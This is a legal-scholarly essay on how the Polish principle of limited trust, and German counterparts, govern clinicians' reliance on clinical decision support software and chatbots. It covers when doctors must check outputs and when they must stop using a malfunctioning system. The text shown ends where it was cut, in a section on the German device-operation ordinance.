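# The principle of limited trust in clinical decision support: when clinicians must verify software and when they must stop using it

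## What the principle says and where it comes from

The principle of limited trust (*zasada ograniczonego zaufania*) is a rule of Polish negligence law. It allows a person to assume that others, or the devices they supply, will perform properly until concrete signs show otherwise. A driver relies on it when crossing a junction on a green light, as does a surgeon when taking a syringe from a nurse. Polish criminal lawyers have recently applied it to software that suggests diagnoses and treatments to doctors.

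Clinical decision support is software that uses a patient's data to suggest a diagnosis, risk, test or treatment to a clinician, who makes the decision. Sitarz and Sitarz (2021), in *Cyfrowe wspomaganie decyzji medycznych w świetle prawa karnego*, an article on digital decision support and criminal law, give the example of Isabel, a diagnostic program for paediatrics. A doctor enters a child's symptoms and findings, and the program compares them with a database of about 11,000 diseases and 4,000 drugs and suggests possible diagnoses. Its makers report that it gets about 95 per cent of test cases right. The doctor may follow the suggestion, order a test to confirm it, or dismiss it. Sitarz and Sitarz add that a good answer depends on how well the doctor frames the question, so entering the data has become a separate skill that traditional medical knowledge does not include.

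If the makers' figure is correct, about one answer in twenty is wrong even when the program works properly. These are ordinary errors, meaning wrong outputs of the kind and frequency expected from a system that works as designed. A malfunction is a lasting departure from the performance that the regulator approved or the makers validated. If an update damaged the database and Isabel stopped proposing metabolic diseases, that would be a malfunction, even though most of its answers would still be right. Much of the difficulty in trusting software arises because a single wrong answer looks the same in both cases.

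### The rule for devices

The principle belongs to criminal law. Under Polish law, only a human being can commit a crime, as Sitarz and Sitarz point out, and there is no criminal liability without fault. When a patient comes to harm after a system makes a wrong suggestion, its maker, its operator, whoever trained it, and the doctor could be criminally liable. The charges would be ordinary negligence offences. *Specyfika obiektywnego przypisania skutku powstałego w wyniku współdziałania w zespole medycznym* (Dąbek, 2025) lists those typical of medical cases: causing death, causing bodily harm, and exposing someone to an immediate danger of death or serious harm.

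Kubiak begins *Karnoprawne konsekwencje negatywnych skutków zabiegu leczniczego* by noting that no provision punishes a medical error as such. The court must find that the doctor broke a rule of caution and that the patient's injury resulted from the danger that rule was meant to prevent. It must judge the act by the state of medicine on that day and the facts the doctor knew or should have known. Polish scholars now generally treat error as objective, a departure from medical standards or from the caution required, and ask separately whether the person was to blame. *Odpowiedzialność za błędy medyczne w Polsce i Republice Federalnej Niemiec* (Guzik-Makaruk, Truskolaska and Wojewoda, 2021) traces how this view displaced an older one that equated error with blame.

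So a great deal depends on how much checking the standard of care requires of a doctor using a program like Isabel. The standard of care is the conduct that the law expects of a competent clinician in the same circumstances.

In a 2021 chapter on errors in medical teamwork, Aleksandra Dąbek and Rafał Kubiak, criminal lawyers in Łódź, describe a relation of limited trust between medical staff and the makers of drugs and medical devices. Sitarz and Sitarz adopt this idea and explain that a doctor need not check at every use that a device is in working order, meets its requirements and keeps to its parameters. But if there are signs of an error in the device, the doctor should not use it, and a doctor who carries on may incur criminal liability. The only example Sitarz and Sitarz give is a 2001 accident in Białystok, where a faulty radiotherapy machine burned five cancer patients.

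The whole statement of the principle fits into a short paragraph, which brings in software in an aside, noting that the error in the device is "in this case" an error in the system. Dąbek and Kubiak were writing about drugs and devices in general. Sitarz and Sitarz themselves extend the principle from a radiotherapy machine to a program that proposes diagnoses. The rule has a long history in other fields, where people had to decide how far they may rely on someone else's work.

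### From the road to the ward

Most Poles know the principle of limited trust from driving. Article 4 of the Road Traffic Act of 1997 entitles people on the road to count on others to obey the traffic rules, unless circumstances suggest that those others may not obey them. Kotowski, in *Zasady bezpieczeństwa ruchu drogowego w świetle prawa*, lists limited trust, caution and special caution as the three institutions of road safety in Articles 3 and 4. Krzemień (2024) calls the second half of Article 4 its conditional part. The first half lets traffic flow, because a driver with right of way need not brake at every side street in case somebody pulls out. The conditional part withdraws that permission when, for example, a car in the side street is visibly failing to slow down.

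German law has a counterpart, the *Vertrauensgrundsatz* (principle of trust). German courts developed it in road traffic cases from the 1930s on, and lawyers later applied it to the division of labour between surgeons, anaesthetists and nurses. In Poland, the criminal lawyer J. Sawicki discussed the idea for medical teams in a 1965 book, before the present Act existed, so the medical version cannot derive from the wording of Article 4. In both medicine and road traffic, many people act at once or in turn, each depends on the others, and nobody has time to supervise everybody.

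Rejman (1983), in *Odpowiedzialność karna personelu medycznego działającego w zespole*, summarises three positions that Sawicki considered on a team leader's liability. Under the first, the leader may trust no one and is liable for every bad result of the team's work. Under the second, the leader may trust the staff completely if they have the right qualifications and stay within their competence, and they alone are liable. Under the third, limited trust, the leader assumes that every qualified member works conscientiously until something in the course of the work undermines that trust. The leader must then act as if the member had lost that trust. Rejman reports that Polish courts had built on this third position.

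She tests it on a case from the 1960s. A doctor ordered a drip for several patients. The ward sister handed out the wrong fluid, which came in the same packaging as the right one, and the nurse who made up the drip did not check it. A student nurse, helping out of goodwill, carried in the bottles and put the needles into the patients' veins. The doctor came by, looked over the procedure, saw nothing wrong and left. The patients died. Prosecutors charged the nurse and the student, and the court convicted both.

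Rejman thinks the wrong people were charged. The doctor had given a proper order to qualified staff and had supervised them in a general way. The doctor had no duty to check which fluid was taken from the cupboard, since that was well within the nurses' competence. The student had done her part correctly. The ward sister, whom nobody charged, had started the chain of events and should have stood trial. Rejman would have judged the doctor more harshly if the doctor had not looked in at all or had given the task to untrained staff.

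The best-known argument for limited trust comes from M. Filar's 2004 work on the liability of doctors, which Sitarz and Sitarz quote. Filar argues that members of a team must generally trust one another, because verifying each other's work at every stage would paralyse treatment. Before an operation, for example, a surgeon relies on the laboratory's blood group result, a radiologist's reading of a scan, instruments sterilised by someone else and a dose calculated by the anaesthetist. A surgeon who repeated all this work would have no time to operate, and would do most of it worse than the people whose job it is. In Filar's view, the duty of care still limits this trust.

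But this argument establishes only that nobody can check everything. A particular check may still be reasonable to require, and reading the label on a bottle takes a few seconds. Rejman disagrees with the majority here and holds that limited trust protects only those who direct the work. She would apply a principle of no trust among those who carry out a joint task: each must check, every time, the state in which the previous person handed the task over, whatever that person's experience and qualifications. She therefore holds the nurse who made up the drip liable. Kubiak, by contrast, extends limited trust to all members of a team in their dealings with one another, and Sitarz and Sitarz present it as the accepted doctrine.

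Actual practice lies somewhere in between. Boratyńska, in *Zasady ostrożności i odpowiedzialność w zespole*, describes checks that remain compulsory however good the colleague is. Surgical teams count instruments and swabs at least twice. In transplant surgery, the nurse who hands over the kidney container checks its label, and then the head of the team checks it again. These checks take little effort and guard against disastrous mix-ups, and a person who skips one cannot use trust in a colleague as a defence. Someone could use the same reasoning to require a particular check on software while still accepting Filar's view of checking in general.

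### How much trust, and in whom

Limited trust comes in degrees. Kubiak writes that it approaches full trust between two specialists but is much weaker between a leader and subordinates. The leader, who has more knowledge and experience and formally heads the team, should be very cautious and lean towards not trusting them. The leader's trust may grow as subordinates gain qualifications and practice.

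Kubiak's reason is what he calls an informational advantage. A consultant watching a junior doctor can easily tell good work from bad and therefore has little excuse for letting a mistake pass. A surgeon has no such advantage over an anaesthetist. The surgeon's opinion of the anaesthetic would be less reliable than the anaesthetist's, and forming it would take attention away from the operation. The deciding factor is therefore how well the person relying on the work could judge it.

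This also resolves an apparent conflict. Kubiak wants leaders to be wary of subordinates, while Rejman excuses a doctor who did not check what the nurses had put in a drip, and Boratyńska writes that the more specialised the helpers have to be, the less supervision they need. A nurse is a subordinate, but also a professional with standards of her own. Rejman would have the doctor's supervision focus on work that exceeds the skills or competence of the person doing it, which fits Kubiak's graded scale if one measures distance by competence rather than rank.

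Even near-full trust between specialists has limits. According to Boratyńska, the head of a surgical team is responsible for any failings of the anaesthetist that general medical knowledge would reveal, and for ignoring the anaesthetist's objections. Likewise, an anaesthetist who sees the surgeon make an obvious mistake but says nothing because surgery is the surgeon's job shares the blame.

Kubiak collects examples from the literature of what ends trust. A team member may make a mistake, turn out to lack the skills that their diploma certifies, or be unable to cope with the task. The division of functions may be defective, or communication between members may break down. Some of these faults lie in how the team is organized rather than in a person, but they still call for more caution and, if necessary, action.

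Rejman adds a case in which the sign came from the patient. Five ambulance doctors, one after another, visited a woman who had given birth a few days before and was getting worse. The first did not recognise the danger and left her to be treated at home. In 1974 the Supreme Court did not hold that doctor liable. Rejman accepts this, since an emergency doctor cannot be expected to make every diagnosis on the spot. She doubts that the second doctor deserved the same leniency, and she sees no excuse for the later ones. A doctor may continue a predecessor's treatment only while it has the expected effect. Once the woman got worse despite the treatment, the later doctors no longer had grounds to trust those who had chosen it.

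A colleague's seniority also does not justify continued trust once a doctor knows that the colleague has made a mistake. In another case that Rejman discusses, a senior academic surgeon had used unsuitable drains in a thyroid operation. The doctor on duty knew that the patient needed a second operation but did not dare to criticise the first, and the court found the duty doctor guilty of negligently causing the patient's death. Rejman thinks the duty doctor should have raised the matter with the surgeon or the head of the ward.

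### From colleagues to makers

Rejman's article already extends the principle from people to products, which is more significant because she is so strict about trusting colleagues. She writes that if the fatal drip had come to the ward ready-made, the nurses would not have been responsible for the wrong contents. Responsibility would have moved to the team that produced it, unless the nurses had a duty to check the preparation before use.

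Her practical reason is that a nurse who takes over a half-finished task can see what the last person did, but a ward cannot directly inspect the steps that went into a finished product. One can add that someone has usually tested a device already. Sitarz and Sitarz mention certificates that confirm a tool is fit for use, and note that in the digital world the individual doctor no longer chooses the tool. If a hospital buys an unsuitable system, that is an organisational error, and the person who made the decision may have to answer for it.

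Rejman also saw a drawback to this arrangement. When many specialists divide up production, a fault is hard to trace to any one of them, and an undiscovered fault can recur in hundreds, thousands or even millions of dangerous copies. In 1983 she had drugs and other manufactured goods in mind, but her point applies even better to software. A defect in a diagnostic program may reach every hospital that runs it and could harm far more patients than one careless nurse on a single ward, and each doctor will have been entitled to assume that the program worked.

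### Three duties

Sitarz and Sitarz ask whether a doctor who uses a decision support system must check that it is in working order, and whether the doctor must verify the diagnosis and treatment it proposes. They consider the second question the crucial one. A third duty is to stop using the system when there are signs of an error. The three duties are easy to confuse because each can be described as "checking the software".

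A functional check confirms, before use, that the system itself is working. With Isabel, that might mean confirming, with no patient present, that the current version is running and that a standard test case brings up the expected diagnoses. Output review is the clinician's assessment of whether one recommendation fits one patient. If Isabel suggests a viral infection, the paediatrician asks whether that explains this child's rash and six-day fever. The duty to stop also concerns the system, but it arises only when there is a warning sign, a concrete observation that gives a reasonable clinician cause to suspect a malfunction. If the program returned the same list for three quite different children, the paediatrician would have to stop using it, not just disregard the third list.

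A doctor can fulfil one of these duties and breach another. A program may pass its test case in the morning, and the doctor may still accept a wrong answer from it at noon without thinking. A doctor may also catch and correct every wrong answer for a week without concluding that something has gone wrong with the program.

The Polish rule relaxes only the functional check. The doctor need not verify the device's working order, requirements and parameters each time, none of which concern whether a recommendation suits a patient. Sitarz and Sitarz similarly conclude that the individual doctor has no duty to check the tool's "certificate". They still expect a modern doctor to know these systems well, and they cite a 2015 Warsaw appeal court judgment in holding that a doctor's duty of care includes obtaining sufficient information about the product in use.

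They are much more guarded about output review. They say a team of medical experts, not lawyers, must work out the rule on whether a doctor has to verify each diagnosis, and the law will then take note of it. They want that rule to be precise, so that a doctor knows beyond doubt how far to trust the results. Until then, they say, the doctor should treat the system's result like an established standard of medical knowledge, which is binding unless extraordinary circumstances call for a departure. They borrow this default from the older debate about clinical guidelines, where careful treatment of a particular patient may require departing from the standard procedure.

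This default is sometimes more demanding than it sounds. To know whether the circumstances are extraordinary, a doctor has to look at the patient and compare their condition with the program's proposal. The default therefore requires some review of the output, though how thorough it must be remains open. The article ends with a comparison between the doctor and the pilot of a modern airliner, who must fully trust the autopilot and other computer systems. That is hard to reconcile with a principle of limited trust. The rule about devices deserves more weight because, unlike the comparison, it has a basis in legal doctrine.

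The duty to stop still applies in full, and it makes relaxing the functional check tolerable. Sitarz and Sitarz speak of signals of "an error in the system", which makes sense only if it refers to a malfunction. If the phrase covered any wrong answer, as it could when read literally, a doctor would have to give up Isabel after its first mistaken suggestion, which would come after about twenty cases on the makers' own figure. No decision support system would stay in clinical use for a month. After an ordinary error, the doctor should reject the recommendation but need not stop using the program for that reason alone.

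Reviewing the software's recommendations is nevertheless connected to the duty to stop, because it is one of the main ways a doctor notices warning signs. A 1968 decision of the Polish Supreme Court, reported by Rejman, shows how a court may treat someone who never checks. A lower court had acquitted a supervisor because the staff had worked for a long time without any visible sign of neglecting their duties. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that trust in one's staff does not excuse a public official who does nothing to supervise them. The case was not about medicine, and supervising employees is not the same as using a device. Still, a doctor who accepted every suggestion unread for a year and then pleaded that no warning sign had appeared would be making much the same defence.

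## Whether software can be trusted as a colleague is trusted

Hospitals buy decision support software much as they buy scanners, but its output reads like a colleague's opinion. Polish doctrine distinguishes limited trust between medical staff and manufacturers from limited trust between members of a team. A surgeon who trusts a monitor assumes that it works but still interprets the reading, whereas one who trusts a radiologist adopts the radiologist's conclusion, often without being able to form an independent one. Lawyers who want to apply limited trust to software disagree about which kind they mean.

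### Tool, standard or team member

Sitarz and Sitarz class current software as a tool, but they treat its result as a relatively binding standard because the data behind it come from the knowledge and experience of thousands of doctors and cover rare diseases that many practitioners hardly ever see. They expect this classification to change as systems gain autonomy, and write that doctors must then approach a proposed diagnosis or treatment as they would the work of another member of the medical team.

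Trust in a clinical standard is a poor model for trust in a single software output, though. A specialist society publishes a guideline for a whole class of patients, and other doctors can criticise it before anyone uses it to treat a patient. When Isabel lists diagnoses for one feverish child, nobody has reviewed that list before the paediatrician sees it, and its quality depends partly on what the paediatrician typed in. At most, the database behind the list, rather than the list itself, has the standing of medical knowledge.

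The prediction about team members rests on autonomy, and it is not obvious why autonomy should earn trust. Sitarz and Sitarz describe increasing levels of autonomy. At the lowest level, an ordinary program carries out fixed commands. At higher levels, a learning system presents results, then recommends actions that a person can accept or reject, and finally acts by itself, at first with human approval for the more important steps. But they also suggest that these levels may differ more in how the system interacts with the user than in how intelligent it is. If so, a doctor can infer little about a system's reliability from its autonomy. A program that reads skin photographs has the same error rate whether it shows its answer to the doctor or books the biopsy itself, but the doctor has fewer chances to catch a mistake if the program books the biopsy.

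In *When Doctors and AI Interact*, Verdicchio and Perin (2022) object to a similar scale, which Bitterman and colleagues adapted from self-driving cars. Its five steps run from presenting data to full automation. One could tie trust to the scale, so that confidence rises with automation while responsibility passes from the doctor to the designer. Verdicchio and Perin find this too simple because it considers only a clinician and a developer, when many more people have shaped the result.

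Kubiak's graded trust among colleagues does not settle the matter either. He allows people more trust in a colleague's work when they are less able to judge it themselves. A dermatologist can judge a program's assessment of a mole and has little excuse for accepting a bad one, but a family doctor often cannot and would be entitled to trust the program more. This is tolerable between people because the specialist who gave the opinion answers for it. With software, the person least able to spot a mistake would be entitled to trust it most, and nobody else in the consulting room would answer for the opinion.

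### Fair reliance and the duty to contradict

Verdicchio and Perin propose a general rule called the principle of confidence, which is essentially limited trust. They apply it, with adjustments, to a doctor and an AI system. The doctor may normally fairly rely on an automated diagnosis, but in certain cases has a "duty to contradict" the system and may be liable for not realising that it was wrong.

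In their test case, a doctor uses an imaging system that fails to indicate cancerous tissue, and the doctor's diagnosis repeats the mistake. Under the principle, the doctor's liability depends on whether the doctor could have recognised the error and how recklessly the doctor acted. If any competent reader of such scans would have seen the tumour, the doctor should have contradicted the system. If the tumour was so faint that only the software had a realistic chance of finding it, the doctor would probably not be blamed.

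Verdicchio and Perin expect this rule to keep the burden of proof off the clinician. They also hope that the remaining duty to contradict the software will discourage doctors from accepting every output just because that looks safer for them than overruling it.

The phrase "duty to contradict" does not clearly distinguish rejecting one recommendation from ceasing to rely on the program. Verdicchio and Perin also apply the duty to a doctor who follows a recommendation despite concrete and serious doubts about the system's reliability, but contradicting a single answer would do little to resolve those doubts. They are clearer elsewhere, where they say that if outputs begin to differ markedly from what the doctor is used to, the doctor must verify that the system is working, if necessary with the help of its designers.

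They withdraw much of the rule in their conclusion. When machine learning makes a system opaque, so that users cannot follow how it reached an output, they call an approach based on confidence imprudent. They suggest that the doctor should then make the diagnosis independently of the system, whether or not it shows signs of malfunction.

Two programs discussed by Verdicchio and Perin show how much this might exclude. Peruzzo and colleagues designed software that measures the corpus callosum, the band of fibres joining the two halves of the brain, on an MRI scan. It compares features such as area, perimeter and thickness with those of earlier patients whom doctors had classed as healthy or ill. If it finds the new scan abnormal, it also calculates which measurements would have to change, and by how much, for the scan to count as healthy, and the doctor can follow that up. Matthews and colleagues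 built a deep-learning system that sorts mammograms into four classes of breast density. They trained it on images that experts had already sorted, with no explanation of why each image belonged in its class, and Verdicchio and Perin consider it completely opaque. Much of the newer image-reading software resembles the mammogram program, so fair reliance would not extend to many of the products that doctors most want to rely on.

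Calling reliance on an opaque system careless seems to go further than the reasons given for it. Verdicchio and Perin accept that certain systems may already be at least as accurate as trained professionals. They object to opacity largely because patients have a right to an explanation and need one to give informed consent. That is a good reason to require doctors to justify a treatment in medical terms, but a weaker reason to call reliance on the system careless. Surgeons seldom follow a radiologist's reasoning in detail or know what happens inside a laboratory analyser, and limited trust exists for such situations.

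A surgeon can ask the radiologist a question. Verdicchio and Perin hope that explanation methods, such as highlighting the areas of an image that most influenced the result, will allow an "alert confidence" in software. But they also warn that a highlighted area may draw the doctor's attention away from the tumour.

### The family doctor and the skin lesion

Jan Eichelberger, a professor of civil law in Hanover, starts with an ordinary referral. A family doctor finds a suspicious change in a patient's skin and refers the patient to a dermatologist, who negligently misses a cancer. German law lets a doctor rely on a colleague from another specialty unless the colleague's lack of qualification, or a mistake, is or becomes apparent. The family doctor is therefore not liable, though the dermatologist may be. The question is whether the same rule applies if the family doctor relies instead on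 an app for detecting skin cancer and the app is wrong.

In *Rechtliche Aspekte des Einsatzes von KI bei der medizinischen Behandlung* (2024), a talk to doctors, Eichelberger denies the family doctor this protection. No second doctor has taken over part of the treatment, so assessing the skin is part of the family doctor's own treatment. In his chapter for Ruschemeier and Steinrötter's collection *Der Einsatz von KI & Robotik in der Medizin* (2024), he treats the question as open and argues that ruling out the protection categorically would not do justice to the potential of such systems or be appropriate in every case. The two texts are compatible if one reads the talk as advice for doctors today and the chapter as a view of where the law should go.

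Losing the protection does not make the family doctor liable for every wrong answer the app gives. Eichelberger stresses that a device malfunction is not in itself a breach of duty, since the doctor would otherwise be guaranteeing that the device works. A court would look at the doctor's own conduct and ask whether it was reasonable to use an app for this lesion at all, whether the doctor had learned to operate it, and whether the practice maintained and monitored it properly. He expects that, for now, these duties will be stricter for AI than for conventional equipment.

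Even so, the difference gives doctors a reason to avoid better software. Suppose that among a hundred patients with melanoma, dermatologists would negligently miss ten and the app would miss five. A lawyer who cared only about liability would tell the family doctor to refer all hundred to dermatologists, who would then be responsible for the ten cancers they missed. If the family doctor relied on the app instead, each of the five cancers it missed could lead to a claim against the family doctor. Following the lawyer's advice would therefore leave five more patients undiagnosed.

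This assumes that the app and the dermatologist do the same job. A dermatologist also asks about the patient's history, looks at the rest of the skin and can remove the lesion for examination under a microscope, so a lower error rate on photographs does not prove that the app alone provides better care. Where the comparison holds, Eichelberger's worry seems justified.

The standard of care will be slow to correct the incentive. As Jonas Botta explains in the Ruschemeier and Steinrötter volume, a German doctor owes the patient the newest method only once the established ones are out of date. The new method must carry less risk or promise better results, and it must be essentially undisputed in medicine. Until then, the family doctor can decline to use the app without breaching any duty. If many doctors do so for fear of liability, the experience needed to make the app a standard method will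 take longer to build up.

Eichelberger's argument concerns claims for damages. It has less force in criminal law, where the Polish principle belongs, because a prosecutor would have to prove the family doctor's personal fault whether or not an app was involved.

### Certified systems as partial colleagues

Eichelberger suggests certifying AI systems and putting certified ones partly on a par with doctors. Another reason he gives is that German doctors may not delegate the core of medical work to people who are not doctors. Present technology does not conflict with this rule, because a doctor plans, starts and monitors the process and checks the result, so the system remains the doctor's tool. If a system treated patients autonomously, it would be hard to call it a tool, and using it could amount to forbidden delegation.

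A certificate would solve this by giving the system a status like that of a qualified person. Handing a task to an uncertified system would then be a treatment error or an organisational failing, just as it is when a doctor delegates to someone without the necessary training. A certified skin app could restore the protection that the family doctor now gets only with a dermatologist. In his talk, Eichelberger calls the idea *Zukunftsmusik*, something for the distant future.

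The certificate would presumably have to establish more than current approval does. Botta notes that a medical device already needs a CE mark, the manufacturer's sign that it meets EU requirements, before it can be sold in the EU. Before a system could replace a referral, someone would have to show that it performs a defined task at least as well as the specialist would.

Treating software as a colleague could also leave clinicians worse off than treating it as a tool, depending on the kind of colleague. An independent specialist takes over part of the treatment and the responsibility for it. An assistant works for the practice, and under German contract law the practice is liable for the assistant's fault as if it were its own. Eichelberger considers it unsettled whether that rule extends to AI. If courts treated software like an assistant, a practice could be liable for the software's mistakes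 even though its doctors had made none.

### The people behind the program

Trust in a colleague depends on the colleague having duties. Drivers, for example, count on others to stop at a red light because the law obliges them to. Software has no duties, and Verdicchio and Perin argue that it cannot be a moral agent because it lacks self-awareness. They admit that this is a problem for their principle, since lawyers generally apply it between responsible human beings.

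Verdicchio and Perin answer this question by looking at the people who made the program. For the brain-scan software, they list the supplier of the scanner, the company that provided the image-processing software, the technicians and hospitals behind a reference atlas of the brain, the researchers who chose the measurements, the programmers and the clinician. Deep learning adds the people who choose the structure of the network and those who supply the training data. A missed abnormality can originate with any of them. The scanner may be faulty, matching the image to the atlas may hide the abnormality, or the disease may alter a feature that the researchers decided not to measure. They conclude that a doctor should in principle be able to trust the system without continuous checks if the designers carry out and certify quality control.

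This is very close to the relation of limited trust that Dąbek and Kubiak describe between medical staff and manufacturers, and it answers the objection as far as the device is concerned. But a manufacturer and a dermatologist take on different obligations. A dermatologist who accepts a referral owes that patient a careful look at the lesion, while the maker of an app promises at most a certain accuracy over many patients. If the maker states that the app finds 95 melanomas in 100, and it does, everyone behind it may have done their duty even though ordinary errors leave five patients with an undetected cancer. The family doctor was right to trust the maker but still had no assurance about the individual patient's lesion.

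Careful dermatologists also miss melanomas without being at fault, so one should not exaggerate the contrast. But a referral at least ensures that someone with the right training had a duty to examine the patient. Trust in the people behind a program supports the assumption that the program is in working order, but not that a particular recommendation is correct.

Verdicchio and Perin acknowledge another weakness in their rule, which presupposes that AI systems are normally reliable. They think it is premature to say so in some cases. A doctor's trust in qualified nurses draws on long experience of how they work. AI systems do not form a comparable group, because one program's success at reading mammograms is no evidence that a skin app works well. The sensible reply is to assume reliability only for a particular product on a task it has been tested on. Alonso, Ortega Lozano and Astobiza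 (2026), in *IA y sanidad*, might find even that too general. They see trust in medical AI as emerging from a relation, and criticise approaches that locate it in individual properties. On their view, a good test record would be only part of what a clinic needs before it can trust a program.

Eichelberger explains in his talk that under German law, a doctor may use a method that has not yet proved itself (a *Neulandmethode*) only if its expected benefits justify its known and suspected disadvantages compared with standard treatment. The doctor must repeat this assessment whenever there is cause to, and must tell the patient that the method is new and may carry unknown risks. Until the method has proved itself, the doctor's duties of care are stricter, especially the duty to monitor. A family doctor would therefore have to watch a newly introduced skin app more closely than an established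 one, even if both had the same approval.

Romeo Casabona and Lazcoz Moratinos (2020), whom Verdicchio and Perin quote, raise a more awkward objection in *Inteligencia artificial aplicada a la salud*. They argue that a person has to check, examine and evaluate the system's conclusion to notice an indication of error. This threatens to make limited trust circular, because the doctor may omit the check until there are signs of error but will not see those signs without checking.

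Some signs do appear without any such examination. A program might suggest a prostate disease for a female patient with no prostate, or recommend a drug despite an allergy noted in her record. A patient may get worse on the recommended treatment. The law on medical teams already relies on signs of this sort. A surgeon, for example, is expected to notice an anaesthetist's obvious failings.

The skin lesion is a harder case. If the app calls a melanoma harmless, the lesion may look harmless to the family doctor too, and months may pass without anything happening. Romeo Casabona and Lazcoz Moratinos are right that some review of the output has to accompany trust from the start in this case. How much that review achieves depends on how good clinicians are at noticing mistakes.

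### When trust never begins

A doctor who was entitled to trust a program loses that entitlement when a warning sign appears. In some situations the doctor is never entitled to trust the program, and so cannot defend relying on it by saying that it had always seemed to work.

One is use outside the intended purpose. Verdicchio and Perin hold that a doctor who uses a system beyond the scope of its authorisation and certification has no basis for any expectation about its performance. Suppose the maker of a skin app tested it only on adults' moles photographed through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin. If a family doctor uses a phone to photograph a dark streak under a child's fingernail, nobody has assured the doctor that the app's answer means anything. A wrong answer would not show that the app had malfunctioned or that the maker had broken a promise.

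Trust also does not arise if the software is not approved for medical use. Sitarz and Sitarz cite Boratyńska and Konieczniak for the rule that in routine practice a doctor may use only methods whose usefulness has been verified. Hospital doctors can normally leave the question of approval to the hospital, which chose the tool, but doctors who bring in a program privately must check its approval themselves.

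In the remaining case, serious doubts about the software already exist. A doctor who has heard credible reports that an app misses melanomas cannot start using it and wait for signs of a problem. German medical device law, which Eichelberger describes in the Ruschemeier and Steinrötter volume, is even stricter. It prohibits the use of a device if there is a well-founded suspicion that, even when properly used and maintained, the device endangers patients beyond what medical science considers acceptable.

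### General-purpose chatbots

These conditions affect general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, which answer medical questions along with many others. Botta explains that under EU law a product, including software, is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it to serve one or more specific medical purposes for human beings. This classification depends on the manufacturer's purpose, regardless of how well the software performs. A company that offers a chatbot for writing, research and conversation is not supplying a medical device, even if a paediatrician asks it about a sick child. If the company sold the same model as a diagnostic aid, it would be supplying a medical device and would need a CE mark.

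A doctor therefore cannot give an ordinary chatbot the trust that an approved device deserves. The doctor has no undertaking from the manufacturer that the chatbot is fit to diagnose rashes. It also would not make sense to treat the chatbot's answer as a relatively binding standard, because Sitarz and Sitarz had in mind systems like Isabel, whose makers constantly validate its medical database. If a hospital provides a chatbot to its staff for drafting letters, that decision does not support a doctor who uses it to choose a drug.

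Limited trust allows a doctor to consult an unapproved chatbot but requires the doctor to verify every part of the answer that matters to the patient. This does not imply that chatbots are inaccurate. A chatbot may well name a rare disease that neither the doctor nor an approved program had considered, and a rule that frightened doctors away from asking would do the kind of harm that worries Eichelberger.

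A paediatrician sees a child with a rash and a six-day fever and asks a chatbot what else could explain the symptoms. It suggests Kawasaki disease, an inflammation of the blood vessels that can damage the heart. The paediatrician examines the child for the other signs, orders blood tests and an ultrasound scan of the heart, and bases the diagnosis on those findings, so the decision does not depend on the chatbot being reliable. Another paediatrician asks for the dose of a drug and copies the figure into the prescription. If the figure is wrong, this doctor cannot point to an approval, a manufacturer's undertaking or a decision by the hospital to justify relying on the chatbot. If the doctor had used an approved dosing program as its maker intended, there would at least have been grounds for assuming that it was in working order.

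Months of seemingly good answers from a chatbot are a weaker reason for trust than the experience that increases a leader's trust in subordinates. A doctor who verified only a few of the answers does not know how many were good. The company can also change the model behind the chatbot while keeping its name, so the doctor's experience may be of a program no longer in use.

Kubiak's idea of informational advantage is more useful here. A doctor who asks a chatbot to put a discharge letter into plain language knows what the letter should say, and will notice when reading it if the chatbot has left out a drug or changed a dose. The same doctor asking about an unfamiliar disease lacks this advantage and needs an independent source for anything that affects treatment.

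## Checking the system before it is used

Before a paediatrician opens an approved diagnostic program, other people have done most of the checking. Somebody in the hospital chose the program, connected it to the laboratory's records, installed the latest update and taught the staff to enter data. The paediatrician took no part in this work and usually lacks the access and technical knowledge to repeat it. Polish doctrine lets doctors rely on such work without testing the program at every use, but a German ordinance requires doctors to make sure a device works before they use it.

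### The hospital's error and the doctor's error

Sitarz and Sitarz assess the use of decision support by three things that Polish criminal lawyers consider in any risky act: the person's qualifications, the tool, and how the person carries out the task. They class a bad choice of tool as an organisational error. The distinction between organisational and medical errors goes back at least to 1955, when the Polish Supreme Court defined a medical error as an act or omission in diagnosis or treatment that conflicts with the medical science available to the doctor. The court did not count failures in organising hygiene, safety and care as medical errors. Sitarz and Sitarz consider this somewhat out of date, because lawyers now list organisational errors among the types of medical error. But a criminal court still has to find out whose task it was to choose the tool.

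The hospital's part begins with selecting a system, and a good result in a published test is not enough to justify the choice. Sitarz and Sitarz cite a study in which an AI model found breast cancer on microscope slides better than 11 pathologists who had about a minute for each image. A pathologist with unlimited time did as well as the model overall and found the difficult cases more often. A hospital that gives its pathologists enough time would therefore learn little from the model's results against the hurried ones. It would learn more by running the model on its own slides from last year and comparing the results with the diagnoses it already has. This validation may take hundreds of cases and someone who can analyse them, which is too much to expect of each doctor.

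The hospital is also responsible for how the software is configured. Suppose a program warns of kidney failure when a patient's risk reaches a level set by the hospital. To reduce interruptions for staff, the hospital sets that level at 60 per cent instead of 20. Doctors will then not see some warnings that might have helped a patient. The software works as designed and the doctors use it correctly, so any error lies with whoever chose the setting.

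The outcome of the Białystok radiotherapy case fits this division of labour. Sitarz and Sitarz report that the district court acquitted a doctor accused of endangering one of the five burned patients and fined a physics technician for negligence. A single verdict does not establish a general rule, and the outcome might have been different for a doctor who had noticed the fault and carried on.

Responsibility may also shift over time. Sitarz and Sitarz write that as a learning system gains more freedom to decide and stays in use longer, responsibility moves from the manufacturer to the operator, and then to whoever trains the system. A program that has learned from a hospital's patients for two years is no longer quite the product the hospital bought, so the manufacturer's original test results offer less assurance than they did at first.

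The clinician still has to know the tool and use it carefully. Sitarz and Sitarz do not regard this as new, since doctors have for decades had to understand the principles of the complicated equipment they use as well as medicine. If a paediatrician enters "fever" but leaves out that it has lasted six days, and the program therefore misses Kawasaki disease, the mistake is the paediatrician's. But if the hospital had removed the duration field to shorten the form, the mistake would be largely organisational.

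### The German ordinance

German law makes a similar division in the *Medizinprodukte-Betreiberverordnung* (MPBetreibV), the ordinance on operating medical devices. The operator is whoever is responsible for running the health facility, and the user is whoever uses the device on a patient. A new version came into force on 20 February 2025. In the draft, *Verordnung zur Neufassung der Medizinprodukte-Betreiberverordnung und zur Änderung der Medizinprodukte-Abgabeverordnung* (2024), the Bundesministerium für Gesundheit, Germany's health ministry, wrote that the old version dealt mainly with physical products and had no explicit rules for software. The ministry was concerned about programs that conflict with a firewall or operating system, updates that go wrong, and the variety of computers, tablets and phones on which staff run the software. It considered the operator responsible for software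 that users employ in treatment.

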